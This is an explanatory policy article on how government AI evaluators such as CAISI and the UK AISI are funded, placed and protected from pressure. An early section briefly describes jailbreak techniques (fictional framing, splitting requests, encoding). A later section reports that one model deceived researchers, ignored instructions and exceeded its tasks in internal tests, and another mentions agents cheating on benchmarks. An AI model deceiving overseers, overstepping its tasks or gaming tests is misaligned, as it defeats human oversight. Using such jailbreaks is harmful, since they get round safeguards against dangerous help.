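# Government funding of AI evaluation bodies and the risk of state restriction of models

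## What government AI evaluators do and what the dispute is about

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Companies evaluate their own models before they sell them. Since 2023 several governments have also funded evaluation bodies, which test models made by others. The two best known are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They concentrate on the most capable systems, which the industry calls frontier models, and on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

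The dispute is mostly about how governments treat the testers and use their results. A government that pays the testers might pressure them, or use a test result as a pretext for blocking a model it dislikes on political grounds. A government could also deny its testers money and influence, or ignore them, and then make decisions about powerful models with little evidence. Events in the United States in 2025 and 2026 have given some support to both fears.

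### How an evaluation works

How testers get access to a model depends on whether its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the weights are public, anyone can download and run the model without permission. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, lists among its publications assessments of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, testers can use the public product like any customer. To test the model before its public release, they need pre-release access, which the developer must agree to give.

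Safeguards complicate the work. A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering questions and answers, or limiting who may have an account. A jailbreak is a way to get past a safeguard. A user might get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse by presenting the request as a scene from a novel, splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, or writing it in a code that the filter misses. Testers therefore want to know both what the model could do without safeguards and how much skill and time a jailbreak takes.

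An ordinary version of a model is of limited use for testing raw ability, because a model that declines to write attack software gets the same score as one that can't. This is why developers sometimes give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards, as SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* explained. If one of these versions can carry out a cyberattack, that shows how bad things could get if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model, but not that a member of the public could get the same help from the product on sale.

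The simplest kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers that a computer can mark. CAISI used nine public benchmarks and an internal one called PortBench to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models in April 2026, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The public benchmarks covered cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning. PortBench required the model to rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language. Other tests are closer to real use. In an agent test, the model gets a computer, some tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice network, and the testers record how far it gets. An uplift study measures the difference in performance between people who do a task with the model's help and people who do it without. CAISI is still developing its methods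 for uplift studies, and NIST is collecting public comments on a draft guide to them until February 2027.

What testers look for and what they find have changed quickly. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024) describes an early programme at Google DeepMind, in which researchers tested Gemini models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (roughly, whether a model could copy itself and keep running), self-reasoning and self-modification, and biological and nuclear risk. The researchers found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. Two years later, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help, and within about a month the US government had expanded its testing.

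Scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. An agent may appear more capable than it is because it cheated, for instance by finding the answer online instead of solving the problem. Testers who prompt a model poorly or give it too few tools will underrate it. Scores are also uncertain because a benchmark is only a sample of the tasks that matter. One of the technical papers that NIST lists argues that evaluators should choose an explicit statistical model for analysing their results.

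After testing a model, the testers write a report describing what it did, under which conditions and, often, how it compared with other models. The report may go to the developer alone, to other government departments or to the public. A finding that a model lacks a capability is always somewhat provisional, because testers with more time or better tools might find that capability in the same model.

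### The main public bodies and their powers

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which President Biden's administration established under a 2023 executive order. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* assigned it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. It was also to defend American technology abroad against burdensome foreign regulation, a task closer to trade diplomacy than to measurement.

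The name changed again in autumn 2026, from CAISI to CAISSI. President Trump was by then campaigning to replace "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", as *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses. The center's page on NIST's website, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 list of tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Most of the center's published work uses the older abbreviation.

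Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements with the institute in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. The parties had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow joint research and testing before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. It also oversees TRAINS, a group for national security testing that draws on other parts of government, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

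CAISI has an advisory role. Its agreements are voluntary, and it cannot order a company to change or withhold a model. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and then turns to the national security problems that advanced AI creates. It asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and it describes this as a "voluntary framework", according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. However, the Commerce Department has told CAISI to coordinate with an office that can give orders, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.

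The UK government created the British counterpart, AISI, in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Like the American body, it only advises and cannot stop a release. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it reports to ministers and publishes research. The two bodies have worked together under both their old and new names.

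The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can do more. It supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and fine a developer. In serious cases, the Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

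China's Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, can also give orders. Under rules from 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The assessment covers political content as well as technical security. Of the four systems, this comes closest to licensing, in which a company needs the government's permission before it can release a model.

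### Findings, restrictions and company decisions

When a model does not appear on schedule, people can easily confuse a finding, a restriction and a decision by the developer. A finding is a statement about a model, for example that it broke into a practice network in seven out of ten attempts, and has no legal effect by itself. A restriction is a state action, by order or by pressure, that delays, narrows, conditions or ends access to a model. The US government imposed one in June 2026, when it briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models. Developers also hold models back for their own reasons, as two did in the last days of September 2026.

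On 30 September Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which it presented as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google released it only to a small group of cybersecurity specialists. The company said it wanted to keep hackers from misusing the model, and its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Google planned to widen access once it considered the model robust enough, and *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) named AI Ultra subscribers as the next group.

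Google had its own procedures for a decision like this. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* describes protocols for detecting when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and for planning countermeasures in advance. Google had also restricted the release of an earlier cybersecurity model through its Fairwind Program. According to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, more than 650 partners were using that model and had agreed to let only their own security staff work with it.

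On 28 September, two days before Google's decision, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. News outlets disagreed about how final the decision was. The Associated Press, whose story NPR carried, described a delay. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported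 that the company had chosen not to release the model, and Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, wrote that OpenAI was scrapping it.

None of these reports mentions a government asking for either decision. Google was taking part in the voluntary US pre-release process and gave the government early access to Argon, but that doesn't mean the government told it to limit the release. In OpenAI's case, the concerns came from its own researchers, and the company had paused training of its most advanced models only the week before.

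This evidence is limited because informal pressure often leaves no public trace. Both cases also came at a politically sensitive time. On 29 September President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord to police the risks of their own systems. The forced suspension of Anthropic's models had come only three months earlier. Someone at Google or OpenAI probably considered how the government might react. Even so, both cases look like company decisions, and nothing published so far points to a state restriction.

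A company can reverse its own decision to limit access to a model whenever it likes and owes the public no particular procedure, while a state restriction raises questions about legal authority, evidence and appeal. Sometimes one model is subject to both. Anthropic chose to share Claude Mythos Preview with only about 50 organisations, and when it proposed to add another 70, the White House opposed the plan.

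### Two opposed worries

Some critics fear that the state will use evaluators to control models. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argued in May 2026 that testing before release would let the government decide which models to hold back or alter, "for reasons that may not be transparent". The article favoured standard tests developed by the market. It also warned that compulsory government tests would slow American developers and might help large companies shut out open-source competitors. Officials were then considering a mandatory scheme, but the June order was voluntary, so these fears have not come true in their most direct form.

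The concern remains because the administration did not disclose the details of its agreements with the companies, and CAISI takes its directives from a politically appointed secretary. When Lutnick created CAISI, he made a similar accusation against earlier policy, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." Anyone who accepts his account has reason to ask what would prevent a later secretary from doing the same.

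Other critics fear the reverse, that governments will underfund, silence or ignore their evaluators. After Trump took office, the American institute waited months to learn its future. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described it as bracing for changes and noted its absence from that year's AI summit in Paris. In 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job of CAISI director after four days. Yet the institute kept testing throughout, and its workload has so far grown. Axios, which had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration, pointed to its published evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models.

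People who hold this second view do not think that a weak evaluator makes restrictions less likely. Officials without findings can still block a model, and they will rely on the developer's claims, a competitor's complaints or their own political instincts. They can also allow a model that deserved a closer look. The spring of 2026 is a partial example, because it was Anthropic's own announcement about Mythos that caught the government's attention.

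A remedy for one worry can make the other worse. If the law required developers to hand over their models and officials to act on bad results, the evaluator would be hard to ignore, but a government that wanted to control models would have more to gain from capturing it. A purely advisory body is less dangerous but easier to ignore. Much of the disagreement depends on which failure people expect from their own government. Some protections, such as a secure budget, may help against both.

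Anyone who sets up or judges an evaluation body has several choices to examine. The most basic is who pays for the testing. Others are where the body sits in government, who can dismiss its head, whether it tests only for dangerous abilities or also for political content, and which results it publishes. A government must also decide how a finding may lead to a restriction, which became a practical question in the United States with the forced suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026. It also has to settle how a company can contest a restriction in court. Finally, it can share the work with private auditors and foreign institutes, so that no single government controls all of the testing.

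## Deciding who pays for the testing

An evaluation body spends its money on computing power, on specialists who could earn far more in industry, and on outside experts in fields such as virology. Its funding can come from a legislature, the companies that make the models, or foundations, and some support can take the form of free computing or borrowed staff. A funder that dislikes a finding can cut the budget, restrict its money to the tests it wants, or hire a more agreeable tester if there are several to choose from. A body that depends heavily on one funder may also soften its reports without being asked.

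### What the existing bodies receive

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. NIST, its parent agency, received about $1.85 billion, so CAISI accounts for roughly 0.5% of the agency's budget.

CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects across the federal government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* splits the loan evenly over two years and estimates the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million. The fund's project page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, gives July 2024 as the start date and lists the full $10 million as transferred, $6.2 million as committed, and repayment at 20 percent.

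The loan will run out no matter how it is divided. Representative Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, told FedScoop in 2024 that "truly investing in AI safety requires consistent and sufficient appropriations." She and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had asked for another $10 million for the institute, but Congress refused. NIST's overall budget fell by nearly 12 percent that year.

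The British government sets AISI's budget several years ahead. The research spending plans of its parent department, DSIT, allocate £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. The total for those four years matches the £240 million that Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported when the government announced the settlement.

Two press comparisons of the bodies' funding differ but can both be right. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer wrote that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. At about $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is $80 million, or eight times CAISI's appropriation. The £66 million for 2025/26 is about $88 million, or 5.9 times the $15 million that includes half the loan. Neither outlet shows its arithmetic,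 but the loan probably explains most of the difference.

The EU AI Office is harder to compare because testing accounts for only part of its spending. It also enforces the AI Act and promotes European AI companies. The European Commission set up the office in 2024 with about €46.5 million from existing programmes, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety.

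### Yearly appropriations and multi-year settlements

A legislature that funds a testing body year by year can punish it for a finding within months, without giving the real reason. It can also influence the work through the wording of the grant. In its instructions for fiscal 2026, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI. Officials could therefore spend less than $10 million on CAISI and still follow the instructions, as long as NIST's total AI spending met the $55 million minimum.

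An evaluator can also lose funding for reasons unrelated to AI. The House spending bill for fiscal 2027 would cut NIST's main research account by $119 million, to $725 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. A cut that large would put pressure on CAISI, which is part of NIST, whatever Congress thought of its work.

Hungary's Fiscal Council shows how quickly a legislature can defund a body that criticises the government. Parliament created the council, a small watchdog that checked the government's budget forecasts, in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Its former chair, George Kopits, described its history in the OECD's budgeting journal (Kopits 2011, in *Independent Fiscal Institutions*). Parliament elected its three members unanimously to non-renewable nine-year terms, longer than two parliaments. The council had its own technical staff and a legal right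 to government data, but it couldn't block a budget, so it relied on publicity. Despite its members' long terms, it needed a new appropriation from parliament every year.

In November 2010 Hungary's Fiscal Council criticised the new Fidesz government's 2011 budget. *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010), a report by the news agency MTI, says the council could not see in enough detail how the government had derived its main budget figures from its economic assumptions. According to Kopits, the council also called the medium-term projections grossly optimistic because they assumed too large a benefit from a flat income tax. A Fidesz member of parliament then proposed cutting the council's funding to a small fraction of its request. The heads of the equivalent bodies in Sweden, Britain and the Netherlands protested in a public letter, and more than 700 Hungarian academics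 and public figures signed a petition. By the end of the year the council had lost all its funding and staff, which the government said was to save money.

Hungary's fiscal council survived in name, but Parliament replaced its members with the governor of the central bank, the president of the state audit office and an unpaid, part-time chair. The council still publishes an opinion on each budget, most recently the one for 2026 (Fiscal Council, 2025). Someone who checked only that it existed and published opinions would have missed the change.

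Kopits lost his position, so he is not a neutral source, but the MTI report confirms the criticism and its timing. It's less clear how much the funding arrangement mattered. The government had a two-thirds majority, enough to amend the constitution, and it also narrowed the Constitutional Court's powers after losing a case there. A council with five years of guaranteed money might have lost it anyway. Kopits thought that probably only minimum standards set by the EU could have saved the council. He also mentions Canada and Sweden, where governments cut or threatened to cut the budgets of similar bodies after critical assessments, but the bodies survived.

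Like the Hungarian council, CAISI gives advice, depends on a yearly vote and cannot enforce anything. However, the council judged the government's own work, whereas CAISI mostly judges companies' products. A government has less reason to resent a report that a company's model can write attack software. It has more reason if the company is a political ally, or if the report contradicts a decision officials have already made to allow or block the model.

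A multi-year settlement makes retaliation slower and more visible. British ministers who wanted to cut AISI's budget next year would have to depart from figures they have already published. They could still do so, because DSIT describes the allocations as planned budgets, which are not legally binding. Under the same settlement, however, AISI's budget falls by 9 percent between 2025/26 and 2026/27 and then stays flat until 2030. Inflation will therefore reduce what the budget buys while the models AISI tests become more capable and more complicated to evaluate.

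### The proposals in Congress

Obernolte has tried to raise CAISI's budget through two bills. The more ambitious is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years. Transformer wrote that the section on state laws had all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress, and that its sponsors were trying to pass other parts separately.

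One of those parts is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. It would establish the center in law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" at that meeting and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill.

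Transformer reported that a House rule had stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Under the rule, it said, a bill can't authorise more for an agency than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, and that ceiling was $20 million. However, the House Science Committee's official record of the meeting lists the $100 million amendment as offered and withdrawn. It lists the same outcome for an amendment by Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, on appropriations and the reimbursement of loans.

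In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science official, told the committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", partly because it competes with private companies for staff. Obernolte repeated that the center would need close to $100 million a year. But as of 8 November, when the Associated Press story appeared, CAISI's budget was still $10 million.

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million for CAISI, but Congress would still have to vote each year to provide the money. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would also make the whole section expire five years after it became law. If the president signed the bill at the end of 2026, the section would lapse at the end of 2031, early in the last fiscal year for which it authorises money.

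The text would require the commerce secretary to report the center's budget to Congress every year, which would make cuts easier to notice. The secretary could also hire experts outside the normal civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's, but no more than 15 of them. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove this limit, then withdrew it too. If the limit stayed, the center might find it easier to spend a much larger budget on computers and contractors than on senior staff.

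### Fees from developers

Developers have far more money than the bodies that test them, and taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay to examine a company's product. But charging developers creates a risk that the evaluator may start to treat them as customers. The severity of this risk depends a good deal on whether a developer can refuse to pay.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the best-known scheme of this kind. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay a fee when they apply to sell a new drug, plus yearly charges. In return, the agency promises to review most applications within set deadlines. Congress renews the law every five years, after the FDA and the industry negotiate its terms. In recent years the fees have paid for about two-thirds of the drug review programme.

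The industry paid fees to get faster drug approvals, and approvals did get faster. *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons hardly changed. It was 3.1 percent (6 of 193) for drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5 percent (9 of 259) for those approved from 1993 to 2000. With so few withdrawals, a before-and-after comparison could easily miss a real effect, and it could not separate the effect of the fees from that of the extra staff they paid for.

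In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were about 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, although the plausible range ran from 1.3 to almost 28. FDA officials disputed the data. If the result is right, the harm came from the deadlines, since nobody showed that reviewers had favoured companies that paid. But the fees and the deadlines are related, because companies had agreed to pay the fees in exchange for the deadlines.

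An AI evaluator that charged fees could face the same pressure. Developers care about launch dates, and the White House order of June 2026 already sets a 30-day limit on the early access requested. Developers who paid for testing would probably want a promise that it would finish on time. A test that stops early is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to falsely detect one.

A drug company can't sell a new drug in the United States without the FDA's approval, so it has to pay the agency's fee and accept its review. CAISI's agreements with AI developers are voluntary. If CAISI charged fees, a developer that disliked a finding could immediately stop paying and stop providing its models. Fees would therefore give developers more power over CAISI than drug companies have over the FDA.

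### A pooled levy and the Gujarat experiment

Alternatively, all developers could pay into a common pool, and someone else could decide who tests which model. The strongest evidence for part of this idea comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Starting in 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, or about $500, which was less than it would usually cost to take the measurements properly, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

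The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest in the old one. Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

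Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they looked believable and attracted little attention. Under the new system, false reports of this kind were 80 percent less common. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

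The study is unusually good evidence that the way an auditor is hired and paid can change what the auditor reports. It doesn't show which part of the new system caused the change, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, higher pay and repeat measurements together, and they say they can't separate the effects. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, a plant could get around central payment with a bribe if nobody checked the readings.

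The experiment is more relevant to private auditors than to a government body such as CAISI, which developers neither hire nor pay. It also didn't quite test a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves and the plants didn't contribute. But it does support a scheme in which developers can't choose their tester, the fee covers the cost of careful work, and a second team repeats some of the tests. Proposals for a clearinghouse that would distribute money to private evaluators rest on similar reasoning.

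The Gujarat approach would be harder to apply to AI. An engineer can return to the same chimney and measure the same gas against a legal limit. AI evaluators have few agreed limits to measure against, and two competent teams can get different results from one model because they used different prompts or tools. To check a result, a second team would need the same version of the model, the same safeguards and a full record of the first test. Assigning auditors by lottery was practical in Gujarat because it had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, but there are only a handful of frontier developers and few teams that can test their models well. Finally, American developers can decline to be tested, whereas a plant that refused an audit risked closure.

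The pool would also have few contributors. CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. If all five paid equally, each would provide 20 percent of the money, and if they paid in proportion to their revenue, one or two would provide most of it. A levy would therefore have to be compulsory, so that a large payer couldn't threaten to leave. Someone would still have to approve the budget, and if that were a government agency, the evaluator would still depend on the government even without a yearly appropriation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees company auditors in the United States, is funded by fees on listed companies and brokers, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its budget each year.

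### Philanthropy and gifts in kind

Foundations pay for a lot of AI evaluation outside government. METR, an American nonprofit that tests how well AI agents complete long tasks, relies mainly on donations. It has said that it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Donations limit the influence of politicians and companies, but a foundation has its own views on which dangers matter and can stop renewing a grant. A few foundations provide much of the money in this field. One of them, Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in its article calling for a stronger CAISI. That doesn't make the article wrong, but if a government body took money from the same source, its opponents could easily use that to question its independence.

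Even an evaluation body funded entirely by taxpayers can depend on gifts in kind from the companies it tests. These gifts are harder to see than money because they may not appear in a budget. The most important is access to the model. When CAISI tests a model whose weights are secret, it will often have to run the model on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer may also waive the charge, raise the usual limits on use, provide a version with weaker safeguards and lend engineers to fix problems.

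Developers are a natural source of computing power, because they have it and evaluators need it. AISI has already accepted some for a related purpose. In 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. The backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits. The credits were for outside researchers, not AISI's own tests of models, which limits the conflict of interest. Still, Amazon develops models and is a major investor in Anthropic, so AISI now has a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose products it may have to criticise.

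A gift can also take the form of staff. H.R. 9363 would ask the commerce secretary for recommendations on recruiting, including temporary assignments of people from outside government. Kratsios likewise spoke of bringing in talented people for "tours of duty". An engineer from a frontier developer might know more about testing models than anyone on CAISI's permanent staff, but would learn how CAISI tests the developer's competitors and might expect to return to the developer a year later. Rules against working on a former employer's models would help, but in such a small field they would exclude many of the people the center most needs.

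### How much one payer can take away

One way to compare funding arrangements is by the share of a body's budget that a single payer could withdraw within a year. CAISI's total budget for 2026 is an estimated $15 million. Congress provides $10 million of it through the yearly appropriation, so it could remove two-thirds of the budget by not renewing that appropriation. The other $5 million is that year's half of the loan.

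Now suppose that a developer gives CAISI computing power worth $5 million. The total rises to $20 million, and Congress's share falls from 67 to 50 percent. By this measure the center looks less dependent on Congress, but a quarter of its resources now come from a company that it tests.

The loan will end, and Congress may or may not raise the appropriation. The table shows what the two shares would be if the same hypothetical gift continued.

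| Funding | Total | Congress could withdraw | The developer could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m appropriation and $5m of the loan | $15m | 67% | 0% |
| The same, with the $5m gift | $20m | 50% | 25% |
| $10m appropriation and the gift, after the loan ends | $15m | 67% | 33% |
| $20m appropriation and the gift | $25m | 80% | 20% |
| $100m appropriation and the gift | $105m | 95% | 5% |

A larger appropriation would make CAISI much less dependent on the computing power that the developer donates. If CAISI lost that donation, it could replace it from a budget of $100 million, but with $10 million it would have to cancel tests or dismiss staff. The larger appropriation would also make CAISI more dependent on Congress, which would then control almost everything it spends.

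The calculation assumes that only one payer controls each dollar, but NIST could also reduce the center's $10 million because Congress set only a maximum. It also treats all resources as equally easy to replace, though a developer that withdrew computing power worth 25 percent of the budget might stop all of the large tests. It leaves out access to secret models, which has no dollar value in the budget and which a developer in a voluntary scheme could end at any time. The percentages are best used to identify arrangements in which one payer could do serious damage, before judging how likely that payer is to try.

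### Whether a small budget is the greater threat

People who want a bigger CAISI could reply to critics of public funding that the center is in more danger from having too little money than from getting it from the government. An underfunded evaluator can't keep experts, rerun a test that gave a surprising result or turn down a gift. It may have to accept a developer's account of its own model because it can't afford to check.

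AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer, and the published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This suggests that a larger staff may help an evaluator find more, but developers choose what goes into those documents, and CAISI may have reported its findings privately to other parts of the government. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. A company might want this because it expects careful testing to build trust, or because it prefers a federal evaluator to 50 state regulators. Either way, at least one tested company does not seem to think an underfunded CAISI is in its interest.

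The argument is much weaker as a reason not to worry about government influence. Hungary's council had a proper staff and did competent work, and it lost its funding after criticising the budget. The Trump administration removed a CAISI director in April 2026 and stopped the center from publishing its assessments in June, though its appropriation did not change. A budget of $100 million would not have prevented either. Transformer, which supports more funding, concedes that even a budget as large as AISI's might not give the center the authority it needs.

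More funding could come with less independence. The Associated Press reported in November that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people welcomed this because they thought it might give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funding. If it did, CAISI would have a new reason to please the office most likely to have political views about its findings.

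The evidence favours public money as the main source, provided there is enough of it and the government commits it for several years. At $10 million a year, CAISI is small enough for one developer's gift to matter a great deal, and $100 million would largely solve that problem. Fees could supplement the public money if they were compulsory and the same whatever the test result. It would be sensible for the center to publish every gift of computing power or staff time, with an estimate of its value, and to refuse any it could not replace within a year. None of this would stop a determined government from taking the money away, but it would have to do so openly and explain why before the next finding arrived.

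## Placing the evaluator in government and protecting its staff

A government can control an evaluator without changing its budget by deciding whom it reports to. Staff in a minister's own department hear about decisions early and can influence them, but the minister can also change their instructions or replace their director. An agency further from ministers is harder to pressure, but its staff may not learn that the government has blocked a model until everyone else does.

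### Four places for an evaluator

The simplest choice is a unit inside a ministry, such as AISI. Transformer credits AISI with more influence across government than CAISI has. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its results inform regulators' work. However, its parent department, DSIT, also wants investment from the companies that AISI tests. Because no law sets out AISI's tasks, ministers were able to rename it in 2025 and shift its emphasis towards security without asking Parliament.

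The United States put its evaluator, CAISI, in NIST, a standards agency. NIST mostly writes voluntary standards and can't punish anyone, so companies may be willing to show it things they would hide from a regulator. Its reputation depends on accurate measurement, which gives its managers a professional reason to defend an unwelcome result. But CAISI's director is two levels below the commerce secretary, whose main job is to help American business. A presentation by NIST (2025) described CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research, so the people who assess the companies also manage relations with them.

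A security service has the most to offer on dangers such as cyberattacks. It knows how foreign hackers work, it can test models against classified systems, and presidents tend to listen to it. The White House order of June 2026 went partway toward giving security agencies this role. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), it made the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly responsible for setting up classified tests. The Commerce Department got only a consultative role. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that in October the president also chose Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI.

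The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check classified findings. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it may have its own uses for a model that is good at finding security flaws. A security service isn't necessarily free from political interference, either. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of the administration, wrote that the NSA had gone through a politically motivated purge of its leaders in 2025 and that CISA had lost a third of its staff.

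The last option is a separate agency created by law. The law can define its tasks, give its head a fixed term and guarantee its right to publish, and a government that wants to change any of this has to persuade the legislature. But such an agency takes years to set up and has no minister to argue for it in cabinet. In the United States, a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026 also weakened the protection that Congress can give an agency's leaders.

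### Formal and actual independence

An evaluator is formally independent if a law or charter protects it, and actually independent if its staff can in practice reach and report findings without interference.

Anyone can judge a body's formal independence by reading documents. The main questions are whether the body exists by law or only by a minister's decision, how long its head serves, who can dismiss the head early and on what grounds, and whether ministers can give instructions about a particular test. Political scientists who compare regulators score the answers and combine the scores into an index.

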